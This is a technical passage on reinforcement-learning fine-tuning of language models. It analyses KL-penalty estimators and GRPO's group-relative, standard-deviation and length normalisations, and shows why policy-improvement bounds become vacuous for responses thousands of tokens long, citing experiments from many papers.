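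Tang and Munos give the general formula for this second optimum, π(y) = β π_ref(y)/(c − R(y)), where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the example, c is about 1.0004, and the formula again gives 0.96.

When the coefficient β is small, the reversal lowers the success rate only slightly. The remaining failure rate is roughly β, so at β = 0.001 it would be about 0.1 percent. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also makes the reward steeper near p = 1, which moves the optimum in the example from 0.96 to about 0.998.

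Tang and Munos's experiments are consistent with this arithmetic. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH with β = 0.001, k3 and the correct gradient gave similar rewards at any given KL. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, a task in which the divergence starts large. There, the correct token-level gradient steadily reduced KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), while k3 reduced it only slightly.

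*EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) corrects the gradient by multiplying k3 by π_θ divided by a copy of π_θ that the software treats as a constant. This factor equals 1, so it does not change the value of the estimate, but differentiating it supplies the missing second term.

### The effect on later tokens

An early token changes which text follows, and so changes the divergence at later positions. A token-level loss misses this effect even if its gradient is correct at every token. Suppose one opening word leads to text on which the policy and the reference model agree, and another leads to 1,000 tokens with a KL of 0.01 each. The second word leads to a total KL of 10, but a token-level loss penalises it only for the divergence at its own position.

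In the gradient of the KL between whole responses, the weight on ∇ log π_θ(y_t | s_t) is

Σ_{j ≥ t} log [π_θ(y_j | s_j) / π_ref(y_j | s_j)],

the sum of the log-ratios from position t to the end. A token-level loss with the correct local gradient keeps only the term j = t. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, prove that the same kind of omission affects any penalty that adds up token by token, even on perfectly on-policy data.

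With the k3 estimator, the gradient of the token-level loss does not match that of any standard divergence between whole responses. The trained policy determines which partial responses the loss covers, but the gradient at each one averages over possible next tokens using the reference model's probabilities.

### Testing the estimators on language models

One way to get the correct gradient is to subtract β times k1 from the reward instead of adding it to the loss. The policy-gradient method then multiplies the estimate by ∇ log π_θ(y), which supplies the second term of the product rule. The first term is zero for k1. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared this arrangement with three others by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, using on-policy data, responses of up to 1,024 tokens and values of β from 0.05 to 1.

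| Estimator | Where it enters | Correct gradient on average? | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | Yes | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | No, zero | Unstable at several coefficients |
| k3 | Reward | No | Partial or complete collapse at every coefficient |
| k3 | Loss, as in GRPO | No | Stable |

Shah and colleagues then compared the two stable arrangements on mathematics and on college-level physics, chemistry and biology questions. At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward beat k3 in the loss by these average relative margins:

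| Model | Mathematics | Science questions outside the training domain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

Training with the correct gradient gave better results in every comparison, though the larger gain was outside the training domain for one model and inside it for the other. Adding an estimator to both the reward and the loss supplies both terms of the product rule, which makes the average gradient correct for k3 as well as k1. In 150-step runs with Qwen at β = 0.1, both versions also outperformed k3 in the loss alone, which supports the explanation in terms of gradients.

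The size of the advantage is harder to interpret because Shah and colleagues compared the arrangements at equal β, and the same β can restrain the policy by different amounts, as the slopes in the single-action example show. Performance also fell as β rose, so an arrangement that restrains the policy less at the same β would look better for that reason alone. They found a lower KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) with k3 in the loss, but concluded that their measurements do not explain the difference in performance.

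Shah and colleagues' recommendation also fails to carry over to standard GRPO. Yao and colleagues subtracted the KL from the reward before GRPO's group normalisation, and training collapsed for all three model sizes they tried. Shah and colleagues had used an algorithm that subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt but does not divide by the standard deviation. When every response in a group is correct, the scores differ only by small differences in KL, and the division scales these to a standard deviation of one whatever the value of β. Yao and colleagues' method, FRPO, avoids this by computing the usual GRPO advantage first and then subtracting, at each token, β times the sum of log-ratios from that token onwards.

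Zhang and Ba disagree with both groups about the later tokens. They argue that when responses are long and rewards reliable, the penalty should act on each token separately, even though the response-level gradient fits the stated objective better. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer questions with a search engine. GRPO averaged 31.2 percent over seven datasets, while WARP, an earlier method with a response-level KL, averaged 10.6. This is weak evidence against response-level penalties in general, because Zhang and Ba compared two separate methods instead of switching GRPO's own penalty to the response level. Yao and colleagues' results with FRPO favour response-level penalties.

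The reversed order, KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), may help in some settings. In Zhang and Ba's search task, training with a low-noise estimate of it scored 42.3 percent, compared with 36.4 percent for a similar estimate of KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref). The reversed order also kept the policy's entropy higher for most of training. Adding a term that spreads probability over more tokens raised the score for KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) to 42.5 percent. However, KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) worked better in Yao and colleagues' runs on mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

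There is also one test of k2, on a diffusion language model, which fills in masked positions over several passes instead of writing from left to right. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, Ou, Han and colleagues (2025) therefore treat the whole response as one action. When they trained such a model on Sudoku, training collapsed with k1, stalled at a low reward with k3 and progressed steadily with k2. They attribute k3's failure to the ratio w, which for a whole response is the exponential of a sum over all tokens and can become enormous, whereas k2 contains only the square of that sum.

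### Training without the penalty

Many recent recipes avoid these choices by setting β to zero. According to Shah and colleagues, DAPO's developers dropped the penalty to let the model explore further and to reduce the memory needed for training. The drift bound supports the first reason, since a large improvement requires a large KL. The *Mellum 2 Technical Report* describes leaving the penalty out as the norm among recent large open systems, but Zhang and Ba cite large runs that still use one.

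Yao and colleagues provide a direct comparison. They trained three Qwen3 base models on about 12,000 mathematics problems and measured pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 responses is correct. The figures are averages over six benchmarks, in percent:

| Model | GRPO without KL | GRPO with KL in the loss | FRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 49.5 | 50.9 | 52.2 |
| 4 billion | 59.1 | 68.3 | 66.6 |
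| 30 billion | 64.6 | 61.8 | 72.6 |

The standard KL penalty improved results on all six benchmarks at 4 billion parameters and worsened them on all six at 30 billion. With only three model sizes tested, it is unclear whether the reversal is related to size. The published error margins come from resampling the evaluation, so they do not cover variation between training runs. The FRPO results suggest that a poor form of the penalty can hide the benefit of having one, since someone who tested only the standard form at 30 billion parameters would have concluded that the KL penalty does harm.

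Evidence on whether the penalty stabilises training also depends on the setting. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs, using fresh data and β = 0.1. The run without a penalty did best. They then trained the same model on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, in a system where generation lagged well behind training. Runs without a penalty became unstable, while k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss kept training stable at β = 0.005. None of the four arrangements has a correct gradient on such stale data, so the stability cannot come from optimising the intended objective. A plausible reason is that even a biased pull towards a fixed model limits how far a series of bad updates can move the policy.

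Zhang and Ba also report needing a small positive β to prevent collapse when they trained all of a model's parameters. Their reference model is a moving average of the policy's past parameters rather than the starting policy, which makes it a gradual version of DeepSeek's resets. On the search task, this change alone raised GRPO's average score from 31.2 to 34.8 percent.

In Zhang and Ba's equations, if the reward's gradient stays constant, a policy tied to a fixed reference stops where the penalty balances the gradient. With a moving reference, the gap between the two models settles at a constant size and both keep moving, so the penalty limits how fast the policy drifts but not how far. The gain on the search task is therefore evidence for slowing the policy down, but not for keeping it near the original model.

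The case that the penalty prevents forgetting is weaker than its popularity suggests. Shah and colleagues found that scores on their science questions fell as β rose, whereas a stronger pull towards the original model should preserve more of its other abilities if the penalty works this way. Their smallest coefficient in that comparison was 0.05, 50 times DeepSeek's, so a much smaller penalty might still help. The questions were also multiple-choice college science, which is close enough to mathematics that better reasoning could make up for lost knowledge. Abilities further from the training data would be a harder test, and neither the penalty nor the drift bound directly restrains the policy on prompts that test them.

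## Are GRPO's group-relative advantages the ones the theorem needs?

The improvement theorem uses the exact advantage of every token, whereas GRPO gives every token in a response the same group-relative score. Subtracting the group's mean does not change the direction of the average update, but dividing by the group's standard deviation or by the response's length changes what training maximises.

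### One score for every token

In the earlier two-token task, where the old policy gets each token right half the time, the prompt has value 0.25. Suppose GRPO subtracted exactly this value and divided by nothing:

| Response | Probability | Score given to both tokens | Exact advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 0.25 | +0.75 | +0.25, +0.50 |
| Right, wrong | 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25, −0.50 |
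| Wrong, either | 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25, 0 |

A right first token gets −0.25 when the second token is wrong and 0.75 when the second token is right. Each happens half the time, so the first token's average score is ½ × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.25, which is its exact advantage.

For responses of any length, scoring every token with R − V(x) gives an expected gradient at the sampling policy equal to that of the theorem's surrogate. The score is the sum of all the advantages in the response. The advantages after token t average to zero whichever token the policy picks at t. The advantages before t are already fixed, and they contribute nothing on average because they multiply ∇ log π_θ(y_t | s_t), which averages to zero in every state. So only token t's own advantage contributes to its term in the expected gradient.

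Even when the gradient is unbiased, the score GRPO assigns to a whole response can differ greatly from the advantages of its individual tokens. If a single token determines the outcome of a 1,000-token response, the other 999 have advantage zero but receive the same score as the decisive one. Only averaging over many responses removes this noise. The shared score can also have the wrong sign for a token, which changes the limit at which its probability ratio is clipped. If the first token of a failed response was correct, its exact advantage would be positive and clipping would apply at the upper limit. GRPO gives that token a negative advantage and clips at the lower limit.

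*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu et al., 2026) shows that, for scores between 0 and 1, the variance of the gradient from one response is at most C·T, where T is the response's length in tokens and C bounds the mean squared size of a single token's gradient. If the variance does grow in proportion to T and the true gradient stays the same size, responses ten times as long need a batch ten times as large to estimate the gradient's direction as accurately.

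PPO reduces the noise with its value model, or critic, but errors in the critic can bias the gradient, and larger batches do not remove that bias. Wei and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, and PPO generally did better at small batch sizes. On mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO matched the PPO variant that relied least on its critic from 256 responses per update, and beat the variant that relied most on its critic from 1,024. On long terminal tasks, GRPO caught up only at 2,048, the largest batch tried, and each setting was run only once. The critics were also given information hidden from the policy, such as the reference answer in mathematics, so PPO's lead might be smaller with an ordinary critic.

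### The group mean as a baseline

The unbiasedness argument needs a baseline that does not depend on the response being scored. The group mean does depend on it, because it includes that response's own score. The effect is harmless, as Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*:

R_i − mean of all G scores = (G − 1)/G · (R_i − mean of the other G − 1 scores).

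Using the mean of the other responses' scores as the baseline, known as the leave-one-out baseline, gives an unbiased gradient. Including the response's own score in the mean only shrinks the update, by 1/8 for groups of 8 and 1/64 for groups of 64. A slightly higher learning rate compensates for this.

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* that using a group mean instead of the prompt's true value, V(x), adds mean squared error that shrinks as 1/G², while the error that remains with the true value shrinks only as 1/G. They call this an oracle property, but the oracle uses only V(x), not the values of partial responses, so the result does not supply the missing token advantages. With a fixed budget of responses, larger groups leave room for fewer prompts, so the best group size is intermediate. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026)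 reduces the choice of group size to estimating a ratio of two variances.

The baseline argument fails if a response's score depends on the rest of its group, as it does when developers add a bonus for diverse answers. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* proves that subtracting the group mean then penalises a response for raising the scores of the others. In groups of two, a bonus for being different cancels completely. In one experiment, a 9-billion-parameter model was trained to match the distribution of people's answers to opinion questions. GRPO with groups of two raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49, whereas an estimator that correctly counts each response's effect on the other's score lowered it to 0.08. An ordinary answer checker avoids this problem because it scores each response separately.

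### Dividing by the standard deviation

If the policy answers a question correctly with probability p, the standard deviation of a 0-or-1 score is √(p(1 − p)). For a large group, the expected update on that question is

E[ (R − p)/√(p(1 − p)) · ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ] = ∇p / √(p(1 − p)),

because the average of R ∇ log π_θ is ∇p and the average of ∇ log π_θ is zero. The derivative of 2·arcsin(√p) with respect to p is also 1/√(p(1 − p)). By the chain rule, the update is therefore the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p), as Davis and Recht (2025) derive in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*. Without the division, the update climbs p itself. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, accordingly classify GRPO's gradient as a biased estimate of the gradient of the success rate.

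On a single question the difference is harmless, because the arcsine rises whenever p does. But a model uses the same parameters for all questions, and an update may help one question at the expense of another. The division then sets the exchange rate between them. The weight of a small improvement in p, which is always 1 without the division, becomes:

| Success rate p | Weight with very large groups | Weight with groups of 8 |
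|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 10.1 | 2.6 |

Suppose an update lowers the success rate on one question from 0.50 to 0.47 and raises it on another from 0.01 to 0.02. The average success rate falls from 0.255 to 0.245. The arcsine objective loses 0.060 on the first question but gains 0.083 on the second, so it rises overall.

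A smaller step does not solve this problem. For each question, GRPO's surrogate is the theorem's surrogate divided by that question's standard deviation. The weighted sum over questions can be positive when the unweighted sum is negative, and then even an infinitesimal step lowers J.

Small groups make such reversals less likely. The last column of the table follows from Davis and Recht's exact formula for finite groups, where a question's weight never exceeds √(G − 1), or about 2.6 for groups of 8. A gain at p = 0.01 can outweigh a loss up to five times as big at p = 0.5 when groups are very large, but only 1.4 times as big when they have 8 members. With groups of 8, the update in the example would therefore no longer raise the objective.

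*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls the reweighting a difficulty bias. Bay and Yearick estimated its size from the success rates of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 215,608 mathematics problems. In the limit of large groups, problems with success rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 contribute 13.9 percent of the total gradient without the division and 24.7 percent with it. In a simulation with groups of 8, the division raised their share only from 14.3 to 17.0 percent.

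The extra weight may help. In the same simulation, which gave each of 6,000 questions its own parameter, the hardest quarter reached a success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. However, separate parameters rule out the trade-offs between questions that could make the average fall. The division also at least doubles every advantage, so part of the difference may come from larger steps.

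Dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch would keep the update scale steady without changing the questions' relative weights. *SeeUPO* (2026) proves that this kind of normalisation preserves a convergence guarantee that dividing by each group's own standard deviation breaks.

### Dividing by length

Averaging over a response's tokens multiplies its score by 1/|y|. If we omit the division by the standard deviation and hold p fixed, the expected update is the gradient of the average of (R − p)/|y|. The baseline p no longer drops out, because dividing it by |y| makes it depend on the response's length.

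At p = 0.5, a wrong response of 1,000 tokens counts as −0.0005 and one of 2,000 tokens as −0.00025. Making a wrong answer longer or a right answer shorter is therefore an improvement under this objective, although neither preference is part of the reward.

Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by the standard deviation and divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, instead of the response length. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MATH with both versions. With GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped rising. Dr. GRPO restrained this growth and made wrong answers on the test benchmarks substantially shorter while maintaining accuracy. The experiment changed both divisions at once, but only the change to the length division explains why wrong answers in particular should get shorter. In a related result,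 *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a model trained on both right and wrong responses wrote longer outputs than one trained only on right ones.

This weakens the popular view that responses growing longer during training show the model is learning to reason more deeply. PPO runs can be affected too. PPO's formula doesn't divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues found that division in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined.

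### Groups with identical scores

If every response in a group fails, or every one succeeds, each score equals the mean and all the advantages are zero. The group then contributes no reward gradient, though a KL penalty can still move the policy. If each response succeeds with probability p, a group of G responses has probability p^G + (1 − p)^G of being uniform in this way. At p = 0.01, every response fails in about 85 percent of groups of 16 and 53 percent of groups of 64. On the 215,608 problems that Bay and Yearick analysed, 44 percent of groups of 8 and 17 percent of groups of 64 would have identical scores. On 11.2 percent of the problems, the Llama model either failed all 64 attempts or succeeded in all of them, and sampling more responses would help little with those problems.

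Without the division by the standard deviation, these empty groups do not bias the average update. Mixed groups are rare on hard questions, but their advantages are large enough to compensate. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, look only at the mixed groups. At p = 0.01, a mixed group of 8 nearly always contains one right answer, which gets an advantage of 0.875 instead of the exact 0.99, while each wrong answer gets −0.125 instead of −0.01. They also prove that a bias remains after division by the standard deviation, but acknowledge that the error of the undivided advantage averages to zero over all groups. Their method, which gives hard questions extra weight, raised accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. That gain is stronger evidence that the extra weight helps than that the original gradient was wrong.

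DAPO's dynamic sampling discards groups with identical scores and samples more until the batch is full. The effect on the objective depends on what replaces the discarded groups. If the replacements are newly drawn questions, the expected update keeps its direction, because the discarded groups would have contributed zero. Removing them only divides the expected update by the overall share of groups with differing scores. The batch then contains more useful data and the gradient is less noisy, but the method requires generating more responses.

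Resampling the same question until its group is mixed changes the objective, because it divides each question's update by its chance of producing a mixed group. At p = 0.01 and G = 16 that chance is 15 percent, so the question's weight rises by a factor of 6.7. When success is rare, the chance is roughly G·p. If advantages are not divided by the standard deviation, the update is then proportional to ∇p/p, the gradient of log p, which favours hard questions even more strongly than the arcsine objective does. *SPEED-RL* (2025) derives that its rule for screening questions with a few early responses also changes the objective, from the success rate to a function of the success rate.

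### Improvement bounds proved for GRPO

The theorem's guarantee does not cover standardised advantages, so Mroueh, Dupuis and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization*, proved separate bounds for them. They treat a whole response as one action and assume that the reward lies between 0 and 1. Let J be the expected reward on one prompt and σ the exact standard deviation of the reward under the old policy. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, their on-policy bound is

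J(π_θ) − J(π_old) ≥ L_σ(π_θ) − 2 · (1 − σ)/σ · TV(π_old(· | x), π_θ(· | x)),

where L_σ is the surrogate with standardised advantages and the TV is between distributions over whole responses.

The inequality is correct, but it can never certify an improvement. With one action per response there are no later states to shift, so L_σ is exactly the true gain divided by σ. The true gain is at most the TV, and σ is at most ½ for a reward between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is therefore at most

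TV/σ − 2 · (1 − σ)/σ · TV = (2σ − 1)/σ · TV,

which is zero or negative. If an update raises the success rate from 0.1 to 0.2 with a TV of 0.1, then σ = 0.3, the surrogate is 0.33 and the penalty is 0.47. The bound allows a loss of 0.13, although the true gain is 0.1.

Unlike in the original theorem, the surrogate and the penalty shrink in the same proportion here, so smaller steps do not help. Without the division by σ, the surrogate for whole responses would equal the true gain and need no penalty.

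The off-policy bound applies to responses sampled from an older policy α. It uses the reward's mean and standard deviation σ under α, measures the new policy's TV from α, and subtracts a further 2·TV between α and the current policy. Mroueh and colleagues conclude that maximising this bound improves the reward if α is close to the current policy and σ is not zero. But by the same calculation as before, the bound's right-hand side cannot be positive either. In their experiments, off-policy GRPO matched or outperformed the on-policy version, but the bound does not explain why.

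Finite groups widen the gap between the bounds and practice. The factor (1 − σ)/σ is 1 at p = 0.5, about 9 at p = 0.01, and infinite at 0 or 1. Dynamic sampling, which Mroueh and colleagues suggest keeps this factor in check, tests the sampled scores, whereas the bound uses the true σ. A question with p = 0.001 has a factor of about 31, but it still passes the filter when a group occasionally contains both successes and failures. The sampled standard deviation can also be far from the true one. At p = 0.01 the true value is 0.10, but a group of 8 gives 0 if every response fails and 0.33 if one succeeds.

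### Training without the standard deviation

Experiments on mathematics mostly find that removing the division changes little. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K for 80 steps. Dr. GRPO reached accuracies of 52.9 and 54.4 percent with two random seeds, compared with 52.6 percent for one run of the standard version. The larger gap between the methods, 1.8 points, is close to the 1.5-point gap between the two Dr. GRPO seeds. *GEPO* (2025) found slightly better results without advantage normalisation.

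Dividing by the standard deviation seems to matter more when tasks are less uniform. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. Over five runs, removing the division lowered average accuracy only from 30.2 to 29.3 percent, but the share of correctly formatted outputs fell from 76 percent to zero. In *GAGPO* (2026), which trains agents on simulated household and shopping tasks, removing normalisation hurt performance more than any other change. Normalising over the whole batch also did worse than normalising within groups, contrary to what the convergence argument in *SeeUPO* might suggest. But GAGPO computes advantages for separate steps, so its results may not carry over to ordinary GRPO.

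Dividing by the standard deviation can be a problem when rewards are continuous. Wei and colleagues point out that the standard deviations of different groups can then differ by orders of magnitude, so the division can amplify the advantages in groups whose responses are almost equally good. They therefore used Dr. GRPO for their main control experiments.

Step size complicates all of these comparisons. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that omitting the division can shrink advantages nearly threefold in groups of 8 and up to tenfold in groups of 64 to 128. Optimizers such as Adam largely cancel a change of scale that is the same for every group, but this one varies with the question's difficulty. A test at a single learning rate therefore cannot separate the effect of changing the objective from that of changing the step size.

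## Does the bound still say anything for responses of thousands of tokens?

The improvement theorem's penalty, 4εγα²/(1 − γ)², is infinite at γ = 1, the usual setting for text. Li, Tsu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fibration Policy Optimization* that, with this penalty, TRPO's guarantee allows an update with a TV of at most (1 − γ)/(8γ) in any state. That limit is about 0.0013 at γ = 0.99 and 0.00013 at γ = 0.999. At γ = 1 it is zero, so the guarantee doesn't cover any update that changes the policy.

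A discount slightly below 1 would restore a positive limit but change the objective. At γ = 0.999, a correct answer after 10,000 tokens would be worth less than 0.00005 of its undiscounted value. Li, Tsu and colleagues add that their result concerns one formula, and that a useful positive limit may still exist at γ = 1. The penalty becomes infinite only because the theorem covers episodes that never end. A response does end, so a bound that depends on its length T stays finite.

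### A bound in terms of length

Qi and colleagues start from an exact identity:

J(π_θ) − J(π_old) = L(π_θ) − Δ, with

L(π_θ) = E_{y ∼ π_old} [ R Σ_t (r_t − 1) ],

Δ = E_{y ∼ π_old} [ R Σ_t (r_t − 1)(1 − r_{t+1} · … · r_T) ].

This L has the same average as the earlier surrogate, though its form is different. The identity follows from reweighting each response by its full ratio, which gives a true gain of E[R (r_1 · … · r_T − 1)]. For two tokens, r_1 r_2 − 1 = (r_1 − 1) r_2 + (r_2 − 1), and longer products split in the same way. The surrogate replaces the later ratio r_2 in the first term with 1, and Δ is the resulting error.

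In the earlier two-token task, only the response with both tokens correct earns a reward. The old policy writes it with probability 0.25, and both ratios are 1.2. So L is 0.25 × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.10, Δ is 0.25 × 0.2 × (1 − 1.2) = −0.01, and the gain is 0.11, as before.

Let ξ be the largest absolute reward and α the largest TV in any state. Qi and colleagues then prove that

J(π_θ) − J(π_old) ≥ L(π_θ) − 2ξT(T − 1)α².

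With a TV of 0.1, the penalty for two tokens is 0.04, twice the limit of 0.02 from the coupling argument, because the penalty uses the largest reward, 1, instead of the largest advantage, 0.5. For 100 tokens at the same TV, the penalty is 198, although the success rate can't fall by more than 1.

The factor T(T − 1) arises because differences between the policies at earlier tokens change the text that later tokens depend on. The policies can diverge at any of the t − 1 tokens before position t, so the TV between their distributions over the text so far is at most (t − 1)α. For rewards between 0 and 1, the earlier coupling argument then limits the surrogate's error at position t to 4α × (t − 1)α, and the sum over all positions is 2T(T − 1)α². Each pair of positions can therefore add 4α² to the error, and the number of pairs grows from 1 for two tokens to 4,950 for 100 tokens.

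Some of this growth is real, not an artefact of the proof. Suppose a response has 4,096 tokens and earns a reward only if all of them are right. The old policy gets each token right with probability 0.99975 and the new one with probability 0.99985, so the TV is 0.0001 at every token. The success rate rises from 0.36 to 0.54, a gain of 0.18. The surrogate gives 0.15, an error of about 0.035, most of which comes from pairs of tokens. The penalty is 0.34, about ten times the actual error. It exceeds the surrogate, so the bound fails to certify this large improvement.

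### Replacing the maximum with a sum

Qi and colleagues also give a version that depends only on states the old policy visits:

J(π_θ) − J(π_old) ≥ L(π_θ) − 4ξ · E_{y ∼ π_old} [ Σ_t TV(π_old(· | s_t), π_θ(· | s_t)) ].

*Stale but Stable* (2026) points out that the expectation called an average TV is really a cumulative total, because it isn't divided by the response length. At a mean TV of 0.001 per token, the penalty for a 4,096-token response is about 16.

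This version avoids the T² growth, but it can never guarantee an improvement. The average of |r_t − 1| is twice the TV, so the surrogate gain L is at most 2ξ times the summed TV, while the penalty is 4ξ times the same sum. In the two-token task, the summed TV is 0.2 and the bound is 0.10 − 0.80 = −0.70. Smaller steps don't help because both terms shrink in the same proportion. *Stale but Stable* states that improvement depends on the surrogate gain exceeding the penalty, but here the gain is at most half the penalty.

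*Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves a bound based on the average KL(π_old ‖ π_θ) per token. Its penalty is the square root of that KL, multiplied by a factor that grows as T², where T is the response length in tokens. If the largest advantage is 1, the KL is 0.0001 and the response has 4,096 tokens, the penalty is about 137,000. For responses of three or more tokens, this penalty also exceeds any possible surrogate gain.

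### Tighter limits on drift

The T² bound adds up token-level TVs as if every change pushed the two policies further apart. *Trust Region Masking* (Li et al.) bounds the drift in several other ways. Its bounds use δ, the largest KL(π_old ‖ π_θ) at any token, and assume rewards between 0 and 1. In its example, T = 4,096 tokens and δ = 0.0001, so Pinsker's inequality limits the TV at each token to 0.0071. The classical penalty, T(T − 1)δ, is then 1,677.

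The simplest correction is to cap the summed limit on drift at 1, because TV distance never exceeds 1. The sum passes 1 after about 140 tokens, and capping it reduces the penalty to 114. Li and colleagues call the result the coupling bound.

The Pinsker-Marginal bound adds up the token-level KLs before converting the sum to TV. By the chain rule, the KL between the policies' distributions over the text before position t is at most (t − 1)δ, so their TV is at most √((t − 1)δ/2). This drift limit grows only as the square root of the position. At the last token it is 0.45, whereas adding up the token-level TVs gives 29. The penalty becomes (4/3)T^{3/2}δ, or 35.

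The Mixed bound uses the KL between whole responses to limit the drift at every position. Its penalty is 2T√(δ · KL_response), which is 8.2 if the response KL is 0.01. That figure assumes that most tokens diverge far less than the worst one. If every token had a KL of 0.0001, the response KL would be 0.41 and the penalty would be 52, which is worse than the Pinsker-Marginal penalty.

Pinsker's inequality can overstate the TV, so measuring the TV directly may help. Li and colleagues suppose the largest token-level TV is 0.005 and the TV between whole responses is 0.05, which makes the Mixed penalty 4 × 4,096 × 0.005 × 0.05 ≈ 4.1.

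The Adaptive bound replaces one of the worst-case factors with the average TV at each position. It equals Pinsker-Marginal if every position has the worst-case TV, and is lower otherwise. If the response KL of 0.01 is spread evenly over the tokens, the penalty is at most about 5.5.

The last column shows how small the token-level KL would have to be for a penalty of 0.01, about the size of improvement one might hope to certify:

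| Bound | Penalty from KL | Penalty with TV information | Token-level KL for a penalty of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 1,677 | 839 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Coupling | 114 | 80 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Pinsker-Marginal | 35 | 25 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Mixed | 8.2 | 4.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |

The last column uses the KL versions, and for Mixed it assumes that the response KL stays 100 times the token maximum, as in the example. If all tokens reach the maximum, Mixed requires 2 × 10⁻⁸. By comparison, Li and colleagues use a threshold of 0.05 for the largest token-level KL in their experiments. At that value, the Pinsker-Marginal penalty for 4,096 tokens is about 2,600.

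Even the best figure in the table, 4.1, exceeds the range of the reward. *Trust Region Masking* nevertheless describes its results as the "first non-vacuous monotonic improvement guarantees" for long responses. In the abstract of the ICML 2026 version, Li and colleagues claim only that the method "reduces the vacuity of traditional bounds", which is accurate.

The example's assumptions give a much tighter limit without a surrogate. If the TV between whole responses is 0.05, the success rate can't change by more than 0.05 in either direction. This limits the possible loss but can't show that an update helps. The surrogate bound is meant to show improvement, but here it could do so only if the surrogate gain exceeded 4.1, when the true gain is at most 0.05.

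### Why a small average does not limit the maximum

All of Li and colleagues' bounds contain a maximum over every text that the policies could reach. Training measures only sampled text, and a small average KL does not guarantee a small maximum.

No function of the average KL can bound the maximum KL, as Li and colleagues' earlier example proves. In that example, two policies differ only after one rare stretch of text. If the KL there is M and the old policy generates that text with probability d/M, the KL between whole responses is d, however large M is.

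However, the example does not show that the reward could fall much. The two policies behave identically until the rare text appears, so both reach it with probability d/M, and their success rates can differ by at most that much. With M = 1 and d = 0.0001, the success rate can fall by at most 0.0001. The example therefore counts against bounds that use the maximum as much as against training methods that monitor only the average.

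### Treating the response as one action

If the whole response counts as a single action, T is 1 and there are no later states to drift, so the penalty 2ξT(T − 1)α² is zero. The surrogate then multiplies each response's score by the full ratio r_1 · r_2 · … · r_T, and its average is exactly the new policy's expected reward.

The difficulty is now noise. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, show that if the ratios at different positions are independent, the variance of the product is

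(1 + χ²)^T − 1,

where χ² is the average of (r_t − 1)² at one token. For small changes, χ² is about twice the KL, which gives these variances:

| Response length | KL of 0.0001 per token | KL of 0.001 per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.22 | 6.4 |
| 4,096 | 1.3 | 3,600 |
| 20,000 | 54 | 2 × 10¹⁷ |

In Li and colleagues' setting of 4,096 tokens and a KL of 0.0001, the variance is still modest. Using 4,096 independent responses that the update had not trained on, we could estimate the new policy's success rate with a standard error of at most about 0.024. This estimate is more useful than a penalty of 35, although it is not a guarantee. At 20,000 tokens or a KL of 0.001, a few responses would dominate the average.

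GRPO avoids this noise by weighting each token by only its own ratio. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) bounds the resulting gap between the two gradients for a single response. The bound is proportional to e^D − 1, where D is the sum of |log r_t| over the response. If |log r_t| averages 0.01 over 1,000 tokens, D is 10 and e^D − 1 is about 22,000. The bound is another worst case, because increases and decreases in probability partly cancel in the product.

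Zhang and colleagues propose a compromise, cumulative token policy optimization (CTPO). It multiplies only the ratios up to token t in that token's gradient term, because the later ratios average to 1 and only add noise. They prove that this partial product is unbiased and less noisy than the full one. They also widen the clipping range in proportion to √t, since the logarithm of the product varies more at later positions. They trained models of 4 and 14 billion parameters on mathematics with a Python tool and responses of up to 8,000 tokens. CTPO scored higher on average than GRPO and GSPO, another GRPO variant, at both sizes.

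The proof assumes exact token-level advantages, but the algorithm uses each response's final score. For any given token, that score also depends on later tokens, which the old policy generated, and CTPO omits their ratios. CTPO therefore corrects for how often the new policy reaches a state but still evaluates each token by how the old policy would continue.
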